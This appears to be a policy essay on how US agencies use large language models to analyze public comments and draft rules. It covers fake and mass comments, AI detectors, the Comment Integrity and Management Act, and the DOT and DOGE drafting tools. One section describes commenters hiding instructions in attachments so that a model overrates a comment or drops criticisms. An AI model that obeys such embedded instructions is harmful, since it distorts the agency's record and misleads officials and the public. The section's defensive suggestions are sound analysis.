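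Models can agree and still be wrong, because they may miss the same things. Reviewers should therefore also read some of the comments the models agree on, along with unusually long filings and any file that the software could not convert into text.

How an agency combines the models' answers also matters. The Department for Transport assigns a theme only if most of its models choose it, which improved the accuracy of its rankings. But a majority vote can discard rare points that only one model notices. Suppose three models each have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing a difficult point. At least two will notice it 35 percent of the time, while at least one will notice it 78 percent of the time. An agency worried about lawsuits should keep any point that a single model finds, although staff will then have to dismiss more false alarms.

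An agency can also test for anchoring by planting wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers correct. Another test is to hide the model's labels for part of the docket and see whether reviewers reach the same conclusions without them. Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers wanted to start checking only a share of responses but needed more confidence in the tool first. These tests would give them a better basis for that decision than a high rate of unchanged labels.

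### Comments written to mislead the model

A model receives both its instructions and the comment as text, and it sometimes treats part of the comment as instructions. Someone who expects an agency to use a model can therefore add instructions to a comment, for example to rate it as important or to leave out certain criticisms. These might be in a part of an attachment that a human reader would never see.

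A campaign can distort the results by submitting thousands of differently worded comments that repeat one weak argument. This can make the argument look like a leading theme and crowd rarer ones out of a condensed list. Spangher and colleagues found that 65 to 82 percent of the styles and argument framings that models used also appeared in real comments on the same proposal. They warn that improving this match could help more generated comments get past filters.

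Agencies can limit the damage by having the model process each comment separately, so that one comment can't affect how the model treats another. They can also compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page and have a person read any comment that appears to contain instructions. The model should have no power to delete or reject anything. None of these measures is foolproof, so some of the planted comments should also be designed to mislead the model.

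### Does machine reading count as consideration?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't specify who or what must read them. Agencies already skip copies of form letters, with the approval of the Administrative Conference of the United States. An LLM can also group differently worded comments that it classifies as making the same point. An official may then read only one comment from each group, and if the classification was wrong, the agency misses an argument.

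Aida opposes relying heavily on AI for this work. She argues that the comment process improves rules because officials have to engage with criticism, and that the law treats written responses as evidence that they did. Once software can read, summarize and reply cheaply, an agency can produce excellent responses without anyone there reading the best comments in full or discussing them. She doesn't think having someone approve the result fixes this. An official who wants to ignore the public can also write the conclusion into the model's instructions, whereas an employee given the same order might develop doubts while reading the comments.

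She acknowledges the counterargument that human officials often become attached to a proposal before any comments arrive, but answers that AI could make this worse. That seems right for an agency that has already made up its mind. But if an agency wants to learn from 100,000 comments, the realistic alternative to a model may be a hurried skim.

Caputo argues that AI could help agencies process comments in bulk, and also help courts, Congress and the public examine the resulting decisions. He cites EPA's revision of its standard for fine particle pollution, which took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 comments. If each had been worded differently, reading them at four minutes apiece would have taken about 27 staff-years. Outside scrutiny with AI puts pressure on agencies that prefer to read by hand, because challengers can use a model to search the docket for anything the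 agency overlooked.

His support comes with conditions. Agencies would have to add a dossier to the rulemaking record documenting each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. The plan's value depends on those standards. If an agency could earn deference by finding no errors in a random sample of 300 comments, it could do so with a model that missed every significant comment.

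Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies to Caputo that greater capacity won't improve decisions if agencies' incentives stay the same. Agencies might just produce better-looking justifications. Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives. Lawsuits over missed comments give agencies a reason to find and answer comments, but do little to make officials take them seriously.

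Other critics focus on whether agencies can explain what their software did. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to the reporting excerpted by SEJ. The APA requires reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said it is generally not possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

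This objection is strongest when an agency uses the model's output as a reason for its decision, for example by citing the share of commenters who supported a rule. It is weaker when the model only finds comments and an official then reads and answers them, because the official can explain the answers. If the model misses a significant comment, the agency is in the same position as if an employee had missed it, and a record of careful testing probably wouldn't make up for failing to answer it.

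Aida would require agencies to disclose when they use AI in the comment process, and perhaps which models and instructions they use. Disclosing the instructions would let challengers spot biased ones. But publishing them during the comment period would also help people write comments that mislead the model, so agencies would do better to release them after the period closes.

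## Identity checks, AI detectors and comment policies

Agencies can also try to limit or sort comments before anyone reads them. Until September 4, 2026, regulations.gov didn't check how many people a comment came from. Anyone who attached a file could claim it contained comments from several people and enter a number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the docket's public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this in July on a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness. The total was 310 when they filed one comment claiming to represent 999,999 people, and by the next day it had passed a million.

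Marcum and Haddad had become suspicious of the comment total for a proposed overhaul of federal grants by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). McKenzie (2026) was among the journalists who reported nearly half a million comments. The site now shows 496,606 received and 164,654 posted, and Marcum and Haddad put the true count at just over 164,000. In their first correction, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), they guessed too low, putting the true count close to the 50,000 or so comments then posted.

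The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. Six days later it relabeled the total to show that it includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals, so the wilderness docket's total still includes the 999,999 people who never commented.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness lands | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The July test |
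| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, possibly an inflated entry |
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated entries |
| Waters of the United States | 121,798 | 2,095 | EPA posts one copy of each form letter |

Marcum and Haddad also compared the two figures for a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found them close in most cases. EPA's practice shows that a large gap can have an innocent cause. The loophole could also explain the gap in the digital asset docket, where the total exceeds the posted comments by about 80,000. Someone may have claimed, truthfully or not, to represent thousands of people, in which case the IRS had far fewer extra letters to read than the total implies.

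An inflated comment count adds almost nothing to an agency's reading time and shouldn't change the rule. The people it misled were reporters and their readers.

### Limits on bulk filing

The question that GSA removed had a legitimate use. It let an organization file one petition with 20,000 signatures and have all of them counted, which is far easier for reviewers than 20,000 letters. In its 2021 recommendation, ACUS suggested that agencies welcome such joint comments.

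A researcher who replied to the July post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The researcher reported that legitimate organizations had not inflated their numbers, but warned that organizers will get each supporter to file separately if that is the only way to raise the total. This is a serious drawback of GSA's fix, because an LLM can word each of those comments differently.

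The researcher proposed instead that agencies let only official organizations file in bulk, for example by asking for a tax ID number. That would stop an anonymous prankster from adding a million people to a docket, but it would not have stopped Broadband for America, a real organization whose contractors invented its supporters. It would, however, have given investigators a name to start with. Informal groups without a tax ID would have to file one letter at a time. An agency could make the rule more useful by requiring organizers to keep proof of consent and by checking a random sample of signers.

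### CAPTCHAs and rate limits

Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA v2, a common CAPTCHA, according to a 2024 statement by Richard Revesz, who then headed the White House office that reviews significant rules. ACUS distinguishes CAPTCHAs, which only check that a human is probably at the keyboard, from technology that makes commenters prove who they are.

A CAPTCHA stops simple scripts like the one Weiss ran in 2019. But some services charge $3 per thousand to solve CAPTCHAs and fill in forms, so getting 100,000 comments past one costs $300. Honest commenters lose a few seconds each, and some people with disabilities may find the puzzle hard or impossible.

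Rate limits slow senders down, but at the regulations.gov limit of 500 automated submissions an hour, a sender could still submit 720,000 comments in a 60-day comment period. A sender who uses several connections can go faster, as Weiss did when the Medicaid site blocked his first one. Rate limits are worth having because they are inexpensive and protect the site from sudden surges. But they do little to protect the people who read the comments, because those readers work to a deadline months away.

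Neither measure affects a person who asks a chatbot for a letter and pastes it into the form.

### Email confirmation

An agency can email each commenter a confirmation link and accept the comment only after someone clicks the link. This works well against stolen names if the filer also uses the victim's real email address, because the victim learns of the comment before it enters the docket. It is weaker against invented people, because a script can open messages sent to disposable email addresses and click the links. The student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality used a disposable email service. Agencies could block known disposable services, but that would also block people who use them to avoid spam.

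The South Coast district checked senders only after their emails had arrived, and could conclude almost nothing from the 167 people who didn't reply. If an agency requires commenters to click a confirmation link, unconfirmed comments never enter the docket, but some of them would be genuine. If one in ten honest commenters overlooked the message or found it in a spam folder too late, a docket with 50 significant comments would lose about five. An agency can reduce this loss by sending reminders and having someone skim the unconfirmed comments for new arguments.

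### Verified identity

The strictest check requires commenters to prove who they are, for example with a government login or a photo of an identity document. Requiring this proof would have stopped most of the 18 million fake comments on net neutrality. Software that only matched names to addresses would have accepted many of them, because one contractor had taken real names and addresses from a data breach.

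Identity verification does not stop reworded letters from people who agreed to send them, which were the likely problem in the digital asset docket. It also takes commenters' time. If each check takes two minutes, 100,000 commenters would spend about 3,300 hours on it, half the time the agency would need to read everything they wrote. Some people would give up before commenting, and the agency has little reason to worry about them because nobody can sue it for ignoring a point that never reached the docket.

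An identity check would deter some of the people most affected by the two recent proposals that passed 100,000 comments. The grants proposal would let political appointees decide which research the government funds, so a scientist who objects under a verified name is criticizing the people who may rule on their next application. The census proposal would exclude undocumented immigrants from the count used to divide seats in the House of Representatives, according to Marcum and Paine. Few undocumented immigrants would upload an identity document to a federal website to comment on it. An agency could verify names and keep them off the public docket, but that doesn't help someone who fears the agency itself.

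One reason to verify commenters' identities is to protect people whose names others misuse. ACUS points out that false attribution harms them and can deceive an agency, especially when a commenter claims firsthand knowledge, as the social worker invented by Weiss's bot did.

Agencies could therefore make verification optional, let anyone submit an argument anonymously, and tell commenters that personal testimony may carry more weight if they verify it. That fits federal rulemaking, where agencies weigh arguments rather than count comments. Verification is more valuable for an elected board or a legislature that treats each message as one constituent's opinion, because fake messages distort its measure of what constituents think.

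### Asking commenters to disclose AI use

A form could ask whether the commenter used AI. The question would take almost no effort to add, and honest answers would help agencies learn how people write comments. But people who want to mislead the agency will answer no, and honest commenters may do the same if they expect a yes to count against them. What counts as using AI is also hard to define. Someone might dictate their own argument and let a chatbot fix the grammar, or ask it for five objections and choose the one they agree with.

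Revesz noted that generative AI might help people new to the regulatory process draft a comment. If officials discount comments that disclose AI use, they penalize those newcomers but not companies that can afford lawyers.

### How accurate AI detectors are

The best detectors are now quite accurate in tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on material that included news articles, reviews and résumés. Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words or text that another tool had reworded to seem human. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent of human text without losing accuracy. The open-source model did much worse.

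Some people can also recognize AI-generated text reliably. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five of these frequent users to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. Weiss's raters did no better than chance, but that was before anyone had practice with ChatGPT. Five readers spending four minutes each on 100,000 comments would need about 33,000 hours in total, so an agency could use experts to check a sample but not a whole docket.

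Even a good detector can produce many wrong flags when few comments come from AI. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. If 2 percent of 100,000 comments are AI-written, it flags 1,900 of those 2,000 comments. It also flags 980 of the 98,000 that people wrote, so about a third of its 2,880 flags are wrong.

| Share written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
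|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its flags become more reliable only because there is more AI text to find. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would reduce the wrong flags in the second row to 490, or about a fifth of the total.

In the last row, nearly every flag is correct, but the detector flags 48,000 comments. If the agency still has to read them, the detector has saved no time. If the agency discards them, it loses 500 comments that people wrote themselves. If 50 of the human-written comments in the docket are significant, and the detector is as likely to flag those as any other human comment, there is about a 40 percent chance that it wrongly flags at least one. Discarding that comment could lose the agency a lawsuit.

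AI detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Newer products may well have fixed this, but an agency should check before it uses one on comments about an immigration rule.

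Agencies can estimate an AI detector's false-alarm rate by running it on comments filed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People wrote nearly all of those comments, so any flag is almost certainly a false alarm. If the detector flags none of 3,000 old comments, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the detector's false-alarm rate on similar text is below about 0.1 percent. Measuring how much AI text the detector misses is harder, because that share changes as models improve and as people edit the models' output.

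An agency that knows both rates can estimate how much of a docket came from AI without deciding which comments did:

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 2.88 percent of comments, and the formula correctly gives an AI-written share of 2 percent. When AI text is rare, the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the agency wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 2 percent, it would conclude that AI wrote just under 1 percent of the docket. Still, measuring the overall share is probably the best use of a detector in rulemaking, because misclassifying a comment then has no consequences for the person who submitted it.

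### What an agency may do with a correct flag

Even if a detector correctly identifies a comment as written by software, the agency still has to answer any significant point in it. EPA would have had to respond to the problem with its ozone plan even if a chatbot had written the comment raising it.

ACUS seems to accept this. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows was generated by software, ACUS recommends that the agency say so when it publishes the final rule. If an agency relies on a falsely attributed comment, ACUS recommends putting an anonymized copy in the docket, which keeps the argument but removes the false name.

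The Administrative Procedure Act gives "interested persons" the right to comment, so it is unclear whether comments that software sends on its own qualify. ACUS noted that computer-generated comments might raise an issue under that phrase but did not resolve it. The doubt is much weaker when a real person chose to send the text. An agency that rejects a good argument because no person submitted it would be taking an unnecessary risk, since it could answer the argument in a paragraph.

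An AI detector's flag is more useful when a comment describes personal experience. If a detector flags 400 letters from people who say they are nurses as AI-generated, the agency has a reason to contact some of the senders before citing their experience in the final rule.

### Federal policy since 2021

On June 17, 2021, ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1, which is not binding on agencies. Besides joint comments and CAPTCHAs, it recommended that GSA give all agencies a common tool for removing duplicates, and that agencies publish their policies on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Under the recommendation, people whose names appear on comments they didn't send should be able to ask for anonymity or removal, even after the deadline. Agencies may post one example of a form letter, but their totals should include all the copies.

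The advice on duplicates has held up better than the advice on AI. ACUS asked agencies, "to the extent feasible", to flag or separate comments they had identified as computer-generated. That made sense when bots typically filed such comments on their own. If half the public drafts letters with a chatbot, separating those comments would split the docket for no good reason.

President Biden directed Revesz's office to consider guidance or tools for all three kinds of comment. The 2024 statement describes steps under way and imposes no requirements on agencies. Revesz reported that one agency had used a GSA tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At four minutes per comment, that cuts the reading time from 20,000 hours to 2,000, a far larger saving than any check on senders has been shown to produce. The office was also working with GSA on further checks when comments are submitted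 and had set up an informal working group of agencies.

ACUS is now revisiting the subject in a project that will examine how agencies receive, publish, analyze and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI, according to Notice & Comment. Its request for public input is dated October 26, 2026. The consultants will present their work to the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028, so new recommendations are at least a year away.

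Congress may act sooner through H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced on July 13, 2026. As introduced, the bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where practicable and, within a year, adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. OMB would have 240 days to issue guidance, and GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

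The human check would not catch a person who pastes in a chatbot's letter. It might catch a software assistant that files a letter at its owner's request, even though the owner endorses every word. The bill separately defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, but it doesn't require agencies to reject such comments.

The bill's treatment of form letters is riskier. An agency could post one version of a campaign's letter and state how many others it received, even if their wording varied. If a supporter had added a significant point of their own to an unposted letter, the public would not see it and could not support or rebut it. ACUS's option of posting only the parts that differ is better. The bill also says it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but that clause leaves out computer-generated ones. An agency might take the omission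 as permission to give them less attention, and would then have to defend that choice in court.

An earlier version passed the House by voice vote in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). A Senate committee advanced it with a replacement text that December, too late for it to become law. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version of the new bill on July 22, 2026, by 24 Republican votes to 19 Democratic ones, according to Legis1. In the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that changes to the text had addressed the minority's concerns. The committee's account indicates that the approved version keeps the human check, the published policies and the OMB guidance.

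The next step after the committee was a vote in the full House, according to Legis1 (2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

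## Agencies that draft rules with AI

Agencies can also use LLMs to draft rules. The public, White House reviewers and courts then have to keep up with the text. Two federal programs have pursued this since 2025, one at the Department of Transportation (DOT) and one from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. Both rely mainly on Gemini, Google's family of models.

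### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In December 2025, more than 100 DOT employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of Gemini drafting a rule. ProPublica reported on the demonstration in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced a document resembling a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the part people would have to obey.

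Attendees remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He was not very worried about fabricated content because he expected staff to catch it. He also reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". That view is risky because the preamble is where an agency answers comments, and the Supreme Court blocked EPA's ozone plan over an inadequate answer.

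Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, adding that the department was "flooding the zone". Neither he nor the department answered ProPublica's questions. The agency lawyer who announced the demonstration had told colleagues the tools would help them work "better and faster".

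One employee said DOT had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. Zerzan called DOT the first agency fully equipped to draft rules this way. Two of the administration's top technology officials doubted that DOT was leading any wider effort, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

Models have improved a great deal since that demonstration, and anyone would notice a rule with no regulatory text. A wrong inspection interval for a gas pipeline is more worrying because reviewers could miss it in an otherwise fluent draft. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

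### DOGE's deregulation tool

DOGE built its tool mainly to remove rules. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the Washington Post obtained a presentation in July 2025 that listed 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations for deletion. Agencies were supposed to finish their own lists by September 1, and each could do so in under four weeks, according to the presentation. A White House spokesperson said the administration was exploring "all options", as reported in E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

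The tool is called SweetREX after its main developer, Christopher Sweet. He was until recently a third-year university student, according to WIRED reporting excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a collection of slides and instructions from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), shows how staff were meant to use it. The slides advertised it as a solution for "regulation extermination", a phrase that Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) repeated.

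The software analyzes each section of a regulation alongside the statutes it is based on, and recommends keeping, deleting or trimming the section. Staff record in a spreadsheet whether they agree. The software then drafts the rule that would make the changes. After the comment period, it groups the public's arguments, and staff select the ones they think belong in the final rule. They receive a draft by email within minutes. Staff could easily leave out a significant comment that the agency has to answer.

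The instructions favor deletion, calling the proposed eliminations "the default case". Reviewers should write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the software would delete, but they need only about one to justify deleting a section that it would keep. Reviewers already tend to stay close to a machine's suggestion, and the extra work of saving a rule gives them another reason to accept a proposed deletion.

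The software applied nine criteria. They included legal questions, such as whether a section has a clear basis in its statute, and policy judgments, such as whether the section's costs appear to outweigh its public benefits. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes and related legal documents, and a model can't properly weigh the costs and benefits of a mortgage rule from the law that authorized it. According to the slides, "complex economic impact" analysis was due in a month or so.

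### The claimed time savings

According to the slides, work on an average regulatory section takes 36 hours without AI and 2.4 hours with it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* presented these as the times for reviewing more than 100,000 comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour baseline was "wildly incorrect", because review often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

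The two figures are probably totals for the whole process, since they match the slides' claims of a 93 percent saving and a fifteenfold increase in output. For analyzing and answering comments, the slides allow 10 hours per section without the tool and 12 minutes with it. That makes the baseline less unrealistic for a rule with many sections, but it is still far too low for most rules. At four minutes each, 100,000 distinct comments take about 6,700 hours to read. At 10 hours per section, a rule would need about 670 sections to allow that much time.

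The savings after drafting are also estimates, not measurements from completed rules. DOGE used the tool to review more than a thousand sections of HUD regulations, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, and reportedly to write all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the Federal Register shows whether the tool produced any HUD rule. HUD did not say whether it had deployed SweetREX, and doesn't list it in its public inventory of AI uses. Without a list of the rules that either program helped write, outsiders can't compare the error rates of those rules with those of ordinary rules.

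### The checks on a draft

Several groups can catch a bad draft before it does harm, but an administration controls how much time most of them get.

| Check | Typical time | How it can be shortened or skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers and experts | No fixed time | Managers set the deadline |
| White House review of the proposal | Median of 34 days for tax rules | Covers only significant rules, and the White House can speed it up or grant exemptions |
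| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days | Agencies can skip it for "good cause" |
| White House review of the final rule | Median of 21 days for tax rules | As for the proposal |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | At least 30 days | Agencies can waive it for "good cause" |
| Lawsuits | Months or years | Agencies can't set the pace, but someone with an injury has to sue |

The White House figures come from GAO, which looked at 107 tax regulations submitted between January 2017 and March 2026. Review times varied widely around the medians, from zero to 130 days for proposed rules and from four to 129 days for final rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which does the reviews, generally has 45 days for a tax rule and 90 for other agencies' rules. It agreed to review rules carrying out the 2017 and 2025 tax laws within 10 business days. It met its time limits for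 more than half of the 107 regulations.

An administration can easily end these reviews. Tax rules were mostly exempt for decades, until Treasury and OIRA agreed in 2018 to start reviews. A new agreement ended them in June 2023, and another brought them back in July 2025.

Faster drafting doesn't shorten the waiting periods. Suppose an agency takes six months to write a proposal and another six to answer the comments and finish the rule. With the median review times for tax rules, a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect, the process lasts about 505 days. If AI cuts each of the agency's own stages to 30 days, the total falls to about 205 days, a reduction of 59 percent. Even if those stages took no time, 145 days would remain. Staff hours may fall by the more than 90 percent promised in the HUD slides, but the total time can't fall that much unless agencies also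 cut the outside checks.

A recent rule suggests that steps other than drafting and reading can take up much of the time in rulemaking. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out how the department writes its own regulations. The public had 31 days to respond and sent 18 comments, most of them supportive. Reading them at four minutes each would take little more than an hour, yet the final rule appeared more than ten months after the comment period closed. The department made a few changes in response to the comments, but these can hardly have taken ten months. Internal approvals or competing priorities probably explain more of the delay, and using Gemini to draft the rule would not have removed them.

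The same rule requires DOT to seek an extra round of comments on its most expensive regulations, either before or after the proposal. These are regulations that cost the economy at least $100 million a year or 75,000 jobs over five years. DOT also defended the procedures as a way to produce better rules, saying it does its best work with "robust public input" and good data. That is hard to reconcile with Zerzan's wish for rules that are merely good enough.

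### Skipping the comment period

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency has to explain the finding in the rule, and courts read the exception narrowly. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use the exception, where they could, to repeal regulations that were unlawful on their face.

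Under the HUD instructions, staff choose among three routes for each change. A notice of proposed rulemaking is for deletions that might be controversial. A direct final rule, meant for routine changes, takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone objects. An interim final rule takes effect on publication and invites comments afterward. SweetREX drafts both a proposal and a direct final rule, because the extra effort is "minimal". Drafting time is therefore the same whichever of those two staff choose, but the direct final rule saves them months of waiting.

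An agency might argue that comments are unnecessary when a statute plainly forbids a regulation, because no comment could change the outcome. That argument doesn't work for a section that SweetREX flagged for costs that seemed too high, since commenters may know those costs better than the agency does.

A single significant adverse comment usually forces an agency to withdraw a direct final rule and start again with an ordinary proposal. A watchdog group can use an LLM to draft an objection to every direct final rule for a few cents each, but it still needs someone to check that the objections are sound.

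### When the number of proposals doubles

Suppose a safety group employs one analyst, who works 1,750 hours a year and spends 60 hours studying and commenting on each DOT proposal. Suppose also that OIRA has enough staff to review 30 of the department's proposals a year. DOT then starts using AI and goes from 24 proposals a year to 48.

| | 24 proposals a year | 48 proposals a year |
|---|---|---|
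| Hours the analyst needs | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| Analyst's load | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Proposals with no comment from the group | 0 | 19 |
| Proposals OIRA reviews | 24 | 30 |
| Proposals waiting after a year | 0 | 18 |

By the end of the year, a new proposal would wait about seven months before OIRA began reviewing it. If each review took 34 days, new proposals would start missing the 90-day limit about three months into the year. OIRA could avoid the backlog by spending 37 percent less time on each proposal, but outsiders would find that much harder to notice than a delay.

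The 19 proposals that the analyst never reaches may matter more. Courts generally consider only objections that someone raised during the comment period. If nobody else raises a problem in one of them, the group loses its chance to influence the rule and may be unable to use that objection in a later lawsuit. In a GAO survey cited by Broughel, almost all of 52 federal program offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes to rules.

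The analyst can use an LLM too. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, a model can read a 100,000-word proposal for about $2. If this and other help cut the work from 60 hours to 36 per proposal, one person could cover all 48 proposals. The model can find a changed definition on page 300, but it can't identify a valve that fails in cold weather unless someone has written about the failure. Engineers and drivers would still have to supply such facts, and the number available to comment doesn't double when the number of proposals does.

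The volume could be much larger for deletions. If an outsider took half an hour to evaluate each of the 100,000 regulations on DOGE's list, the review would take about 29 staff-years. Many deletions would be uncontroversial, but someone would have to read the regulations to identify which ones.

### Whether AI frees up experts

The HUD slides say that automating the tedious work would free lawyers and policy staff for "high-value work". This is the best argument for AI drafting. Much of a rule is standard sections and cross-references, and an expert who spends less time on them could spend more on the engineering. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that agencies should try the tools, with a lot of skepticism.

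Whether this happens depends partly on how long checking takes. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that proper checking would probably take longer than having experts write the supporting record. Reviewers would have to verify every item the model used and also look for important evidence it had missed.

Drafting with AI could save an agency time on some rules and lose it time on others, depending on how long the claims take to check. Suppose an expert needs 150 hours to write a proposal containing 300 factual and legal claims. If a reviewer can verify each claim in an AI draft in 20 minutes, checking takes 100 hours and the agency saves 50. At 40 minutes per claim, checking takes 200 hours and the agency loses 50. Better models may make fewer errors, but reviewers may still have just as many claims to check. The HUD slides allow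 half an hour of work on each section at the drafting stage, or three minutes per claim if a section depends on ten claims.

An agency can use the saved time to write more rules instead of better ones, and Zerzan's remarks suggest that DOT's leaders wanted more rules. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that DOT hoped to hand to AI. Some of those experts have already left, as the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee told ProPublica that the presenter seemed to picture a future in which staff would proofread what the machine wrote.

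An agency could test the argument by having two teams draft similar rules, only one of them using AI, and asking outside specialists to look for errors without knowing which team wrote which rule. It should count the hours spent checking and correcting the rules as well as drafting them.

### Better decisions or better justifications

Broughel worries about better-looking justifications because, he argues, an agency's published reasoning may not be the reasoning it used. In his view, officials mostly shape decisions outside the process the public sees.

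Staff using SweetREX start from a presumption that a rule should be removed. If they disagree with a recommendation, they explain why in a spreadsheet cell "as you would to a co-worker", and the model works the explanation into the draft. This saves typing when the explanation is good, but the model can also turn a weak reason into several pages of confident legal prose.

Longer explanations used to be some evidence of effort. According to GAO, analysts found that tax rules reviewed by OIRA had longer preambles on average than unreviewed ones, and they took this as a sign that the reviews had led Treasury to explain itself more fully. That inference was reasonable for rules written by people, but an LLM can double the length of a preamble in seconds, so reviewers will learn very little from the length of AI-drafted rules.

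Caputo hopes that AI will make government reasoning easier to inspect, and SweetREX does produce records that help with this. For each section, its spreadsheet can show the model's recommendation, the statutory provisions it identified as most relevant, and a reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Traditional drafting rarely produces such an organized record.

But the public can inspect that trail only if the agency releases it. HUD withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE's team used AI to choose regulations to change, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. It relied on an exemption from the public records law that protects candid internal discussion. One page of the slides it did release, titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance," shows little more than the name of that exemption. Caputo is probably right about what the technology makes possible, but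 HUD's conduct supports Broughel's view of what agencies will do with it unless the law requires more.

Agencies could largely settle this by publishing the model's recommendations, the instructions it received and the staff's changes with each proposal. Commenters could then see, for example, that the model had recommended keeping a section and an official had overruled it in one sentence. Agencies would object that staff will write less candidly if they expect publication. That concern is stronger for employees' notes than for the instructions given to a model.

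### How courts might treat AI-drafted rules

SEJ excerpts a warning that courts may overturn rules when nobody can explain the AI's reasoning. The warning covers drafting as well as comment analysis. Skerry cites legal scholars who go further and read the APA as requiring substantive human involvement, which would prevent an agency from handing the whole job to AI.

Neither argument makes an AI-drafted rule automatically unlawful. Courts usually judge a rule by its published reasons and the evidence in the docket, and seldom ask how officials reached their views. If an official understands the draft, agrees with it and can point to evidence for each step, it should matter little that Gemini wrote the first version, just as a speechwriter's involvement doesn't make a policy arbitrary.

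The agency faces more legal risk if it treats the model's assessment as evidence. "The analysis found that this rule's costs exceed its benefits" is a poor reason if the analysis is only a model's assessment of the statute. Agencies have to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule so that commenters can challenge them. According to the HUD slides, the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect agencies in court, but an agency that keeps the basis for those flags secret will struggle to defend a rule with them.

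It would be easier for a challenger to prove that an agency cited fabricated sources or left a significant comment unanswered in the preamble. Courts can also reject a reason they find to be a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department gave a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Internal instructions that make deletion the default could help a challenger argue that a rule's stated reasons came after the decision.

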